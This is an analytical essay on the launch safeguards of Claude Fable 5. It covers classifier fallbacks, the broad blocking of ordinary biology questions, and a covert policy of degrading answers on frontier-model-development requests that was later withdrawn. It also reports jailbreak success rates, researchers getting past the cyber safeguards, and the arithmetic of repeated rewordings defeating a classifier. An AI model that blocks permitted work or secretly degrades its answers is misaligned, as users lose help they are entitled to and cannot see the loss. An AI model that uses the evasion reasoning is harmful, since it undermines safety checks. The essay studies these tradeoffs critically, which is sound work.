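Tests before launch suggest that the safeguards were much harder to defeat than earlier ones. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get several models to carry out short cybersecurity tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, and on 5% with Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single harmful questions within hours, but after about two more days it still could not reliably complete long tasks. None of these tests separates the effect of the margin from that of better classifiers. They also measure only resistance to attack, and the system card gives no comparable figure for how many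 acceptable security requests the classifiers block.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as acceptable. The cyber classifiers block harmful requests, requests in the safety margin, and a group between the two that clearly concerns security but could be defensive, such as requests to find vulnerabilities in one's own software. Anthropic intends to block this middle group, so by its own standard, blocking a defender who makes such a request is not a mistake.

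### What users lost

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the launch safeguards left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. A session can contain many requests, so this can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that the January classifiers refused. If 5% of sessions contained one flagged request each, and sessions averaged ten requests, Fable's classifiers would have flagged 0.5% of requests, ten times the January rate. Some increase was to be expected because Fable's classifiers covered far more subjects.

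The average also doesn't show who was affected. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged that almost all biology queries were blocked at launch. If biology made up 2% of sessions, interrupting nearly all of them would add only about two percentage points to the overall rate, but a biology teacher would hardly be able to use Fable for work. The same post says users would now see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results or symptoms, or tried to learn biology, so these ordinary questions had evidently been among those going to the weaker model.

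Anthropic's usual test of over-refusal did not reveal the problem. On harmless but sensitive prompts in seven languages, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai, compared with 0.35% and 0.49% for Opus 4.8. The test counts prompts that the model declined to engage with, so it does not count a prompt that Opus answers after a fallback. A company could therefore send most biology questions to another model and still report almost no over-refusal. The test prompts also cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, not the subjects that the new classifiers were built to detect.

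Capability tests are more useful here because Anthropic reports some of them for both Mythos 5 without the safeguards and Fable 5 with them. The two versions of SWE-bench test software engineering, OSWorld tests using a computer's screen and controls, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a command line. Anthropic published no Fable scores for the last two tests in the table, which cover life sciences and healthcare.

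| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions | 46.1% | – | 40% |
| HealthBench Professional | 66.0% | – | 56.9% |

The safeguards barely affected performance on ordinary software engineering. On Terminal-Bench, however, 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8, which finished them. Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos, so the safeguards cancelled about 70% of Mythos's 5.3-point advantage over Opus.

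This loss is larger than expected from the fallback rate. If Opus had earned its average score on a fifth of the attempts, Fable would have lost only about 1.1 points. Opus may be especially weak on the flagged tasks, or it may be hard for one model to take over another's half-finished work. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since each score is based on 445 attempts at 89 tasks.

The cyber classifiers also block one whole category of task, so Anthropic reports no separate score for Fable on ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, without the source code. Programmers do much the same thing to replace old software whose code has been lost, but attackers also use this skill.

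For biology and medicine, the last two rows show roughly what a user loses each time a request falls back. A clinician gets a model that scores nine points lower on HealthBench Professional. Researchers may lose more on long projects. In one exercise, pairs of one biologist and one language model expert used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist did better than all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic ran the exercise to look for dangerous abilities, but it also shows what an honest plant scientist could gain. Nobody repeated it with Opus 4.8, so it is unknown how much of this benefit a user would keep after a fallback.

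*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that, despite these losses, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first on its Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallback switched on. A broad index can hide the loss of a narrow subject, as MMLU did in the filtering experiments.

### A stricter cyber classifier and a looser biology one

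On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code to demonstrate a vulnerability. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

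Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says the classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often, so nobody outside Anthropic can judge the tradeoff.

Anthropic's own account suggests that the new classifier had little direct benefit. The company found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards, but without Fable's larger safety margin. The classifier may still be useful if the technique could have led to more dangerous requests. But it inconveniences programmers every day, and Anthropic's clearest benefit was the government's agreement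 to let the model back on the market.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cyber-related prompts into those to allow, monitor or block. When a false positive leads only to monitoring, the user loses some privacy but can keep working.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

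The 85% figure implies that about 850 of every 1,000 biology requests that fell back in June would now go through. If all 850 were acceptable, the original classifier's precision was at most 15%, even counting every request still blocked as a correct catch. This rough estimate assumes that the tests resembled real traffic and that the new classifier misses no more harmful requests than the old one did. Anthropic gives no figures for either.

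Under the new rules, the classifier distinguished between cases that the first version had treated alike, such as a patient's question about a lab result and a question about designing a molecule. Moving the threshold would instead have let through more of everything with a low score, harmful or not. A broad filter can therefore be a reasonable start if the operator later refines it. In this case, people with everyday biology questions waited two months for the improvement, including nearly three weeks when the model was offline.

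Fable still falls back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse, so the early questions in such a project would look like questions about a poison.

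Flagged biology requests now fall back to the newer Opus 5, so users lose less when the classifier flags a harmless request. Improving the fallback model reduces this loss even if the classifier stays the same. But the fallback model can only improve so far, because it has to remain less useful than Fable 5 to someone building a weapon.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described the same arrangement. The general-use version has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and a Mythos version of the same model has different safeguards.

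### Access for verified professionals

A classifier cannot tell from the text alone whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine laboratory or from someone pretending to work in one, so Anthropic also looks at who is asking. It gave Mythos 5 first to partners in Project Glasswing, who defend widely used software. At launch, it directed other security professionals to its Cyber Verification Program, which gave them Opus 4.8 rather than Fable for dual-use work.

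In the system card, Anthropic promised trusted access to Mythos 5 for vetted users with specific beneficial biology projects. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers proposed a similar arrangement to Wei, with a restricted model for nearly everyone and a fuller one for registered biologists. Doing this by filtering the training data would require two sets of weights. With classifiers, Anthropic can serve both groups from one set and change a customer's access through an account setting. But the full knowledge remains in the weights, and Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of stealing them.

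Verification also changes the base rate of dangerous requests. If one biology request in 10,000 from the public is dangerous, but only one in a million from verified laboratories, the same classifier has far lower precision on the laboratories' requests, so there is more reason to loosen it for them. This benefits people who can prove where they work, but a student, a retired virologist or a researcher at a small institute abroad may ask equally legitimate questions and find it harder to qualify.

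### The safeguard that users could not see

The original system card described a different approach to requests about frontier model development, such as building software that prepares pretraining data, infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, or specialised chips. Anthropic has removed this passage from the card, but Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserved it.

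According to the passage, Fable would not fall back to another model on these subjects, and users would see no sign of the safeguards. These would limit Fable's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Prompt modification changes the text before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. A steering vector changes the model's activations while it writes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the operator can switch on only for chosen requests. With any of these three methods, the reply still comes from Fable and can look like the best answer the model can produce.

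Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also said that its terms already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, and that without enforcement, the developers most willing to break this rule would gain the most.

In the revised card's section on model welfare, Anthropic describes the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which is one more clue about how it worked. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress in the model. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and activations, and found no increase with the version it launched.

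Steering often has side effects in open models, so repeated reasoning failures are the kind of damage one would expect from a crude intervention. But the card does not specify which method the prototypes used, how often the failures occurred or how the developers fixed them. The original passage mentions steering vectors only as one of three examples. Fable 5 is therefore evidence that a large developer was prepared to use steering as a commercial safeguard, but it does not show whether steering ran in the product or how well it worked.

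### Objections and reversal

Critics found the passage within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calls it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes of "secret sabotage" and says the policy strengthens the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objects that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its relative power.

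Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist, worried about the safeguard's effect on research that applies AI to other fields. Training a model to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease takes some of the same engineering as training a chatbot. If the safeguard misclassified the medical work as chatbot development, the researchers would get worse help without knowing it.

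Some of these objections are to the secrecy and others are to the restriction itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary, accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, and calls only the concealment a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the end of the concealment but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Making the safeguard visible could satisfy the commentary's objection but not Willison's, and it did not address the imbalance that worried Howard.

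The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made the wrong tradeoff and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for biology and cybersecurity already did. It revised the system card on 11 June. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic launch quickly "with very few false positives".

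### Did hiding the safeguard reduce false positives?

The reasoning makes sense, within limits. Suppose each rewording of a prohibited request has a 2% chance of getting past a classifier. Someone who tries 50 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and if blocks are visible, they can see at once which attempts failed. The operator therefore has to widen the safety margin. If the safeguard is hidden, the same person can't easily tell a weakened answer from a good one, so the operator can set the boundary closer to the requests it wants to stop.

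But users can also probe a hidden safeguard, with more effort. An engineer can test how efficiently the model-training code Fable writes runs, and compare it with another model's code. The companies that Anthropic was most concerned about have the staff and computers to do this, and the system card disclosed the safeguard, so they knew to look. A small laboratory or a student would be less able to detect it, so the concealment might have worked best against the people it was least meant to affect.

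Steering also requires a classifier to select which requests get weakened responses, in this case 0.03% of traffic. The number of false positives depends on that selection. Steering, a changed prompt and a fallback differ only in what happens to the selected requests. If hiding the safeguard allowed a narrower selection, the gain came from the secrecy, and Anthropic would have gained as much by silently switching models.

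The 0.03% also does not show that false positives were few. It estimated the share of traffic the safeguard would affect, rightly or wrongly, so it limits the number of mistakes but does not show what fraction of the affected traffic was correctly flagged. Anthropic does not appear to have published a measurement to support the words "very few", and the hidden version was in use too briefly to allow much time for one.

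The other estimate is less reassuring than it looks, because the affected requests could be concentrated in a few organisations. If that 0.03% of all traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount, the safeguard would weaken the answers to 30% of their requests. The share would be lower for large customers, which send more than average. Still, an organisation that the classifier misjudged would repeatedly get poor answers on the work that mattered most to it, rather than one poor answer in 3,000.

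Anthropic's warning about more false positives after the change is consistent with its claim that visible safeguards need a wider margin, but equally consistent with the company having built the replacement in a hurry. According to the revised card, the classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The card no longer estimates the share of traffic affected, so readers cannot compare the two versions.

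Even if the hidden safeguard made fewer mistakes, each mistake could do more harm. After a visible fallback, the user gets Opus 4.8's best answer and knows where it came from. Anthropic never said how far the hidden version would reduce Fable's effectiveness, so its answer might have been worse than Opus's, and the user might act on it without knowing it was degraded. A team could spend a week of computing time on a flawed training setup and then look for the fault in its own data. The earlier defence of fallback, that it leaves nobody worse off than before the launch, does not apply here.

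Mistakes of this kind are also hard to correct. The programmers who complained about Copilot could see that it had stopped responding, even though they did not know why. Someone who receives a slightly worse answer has no visible failure to report, so Anthropic could not have judged its false positives from a lack of complaints. It knew which requests were affected and could have had people review a sample, but outsiders would have had to trust its count. The biology classifier, by contrast, visibly frustrated users from the first day, and Anthropic reworked it within two months.

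Anthropic made the safeguard visible and replaced steering with fallback to Opus 4.8 at the same time. It could instead have kept steering Fable and shown a notice such as "this answer is limited because it concerns frontier model development". Users could then have objected to mistakes or taken the question to another model. For some requests, a limited answer from Fable might be more useful than a full one from Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have lost the narrower targeting it wanted from secrecy, but it could have compared steering and fallback directly on real requests.
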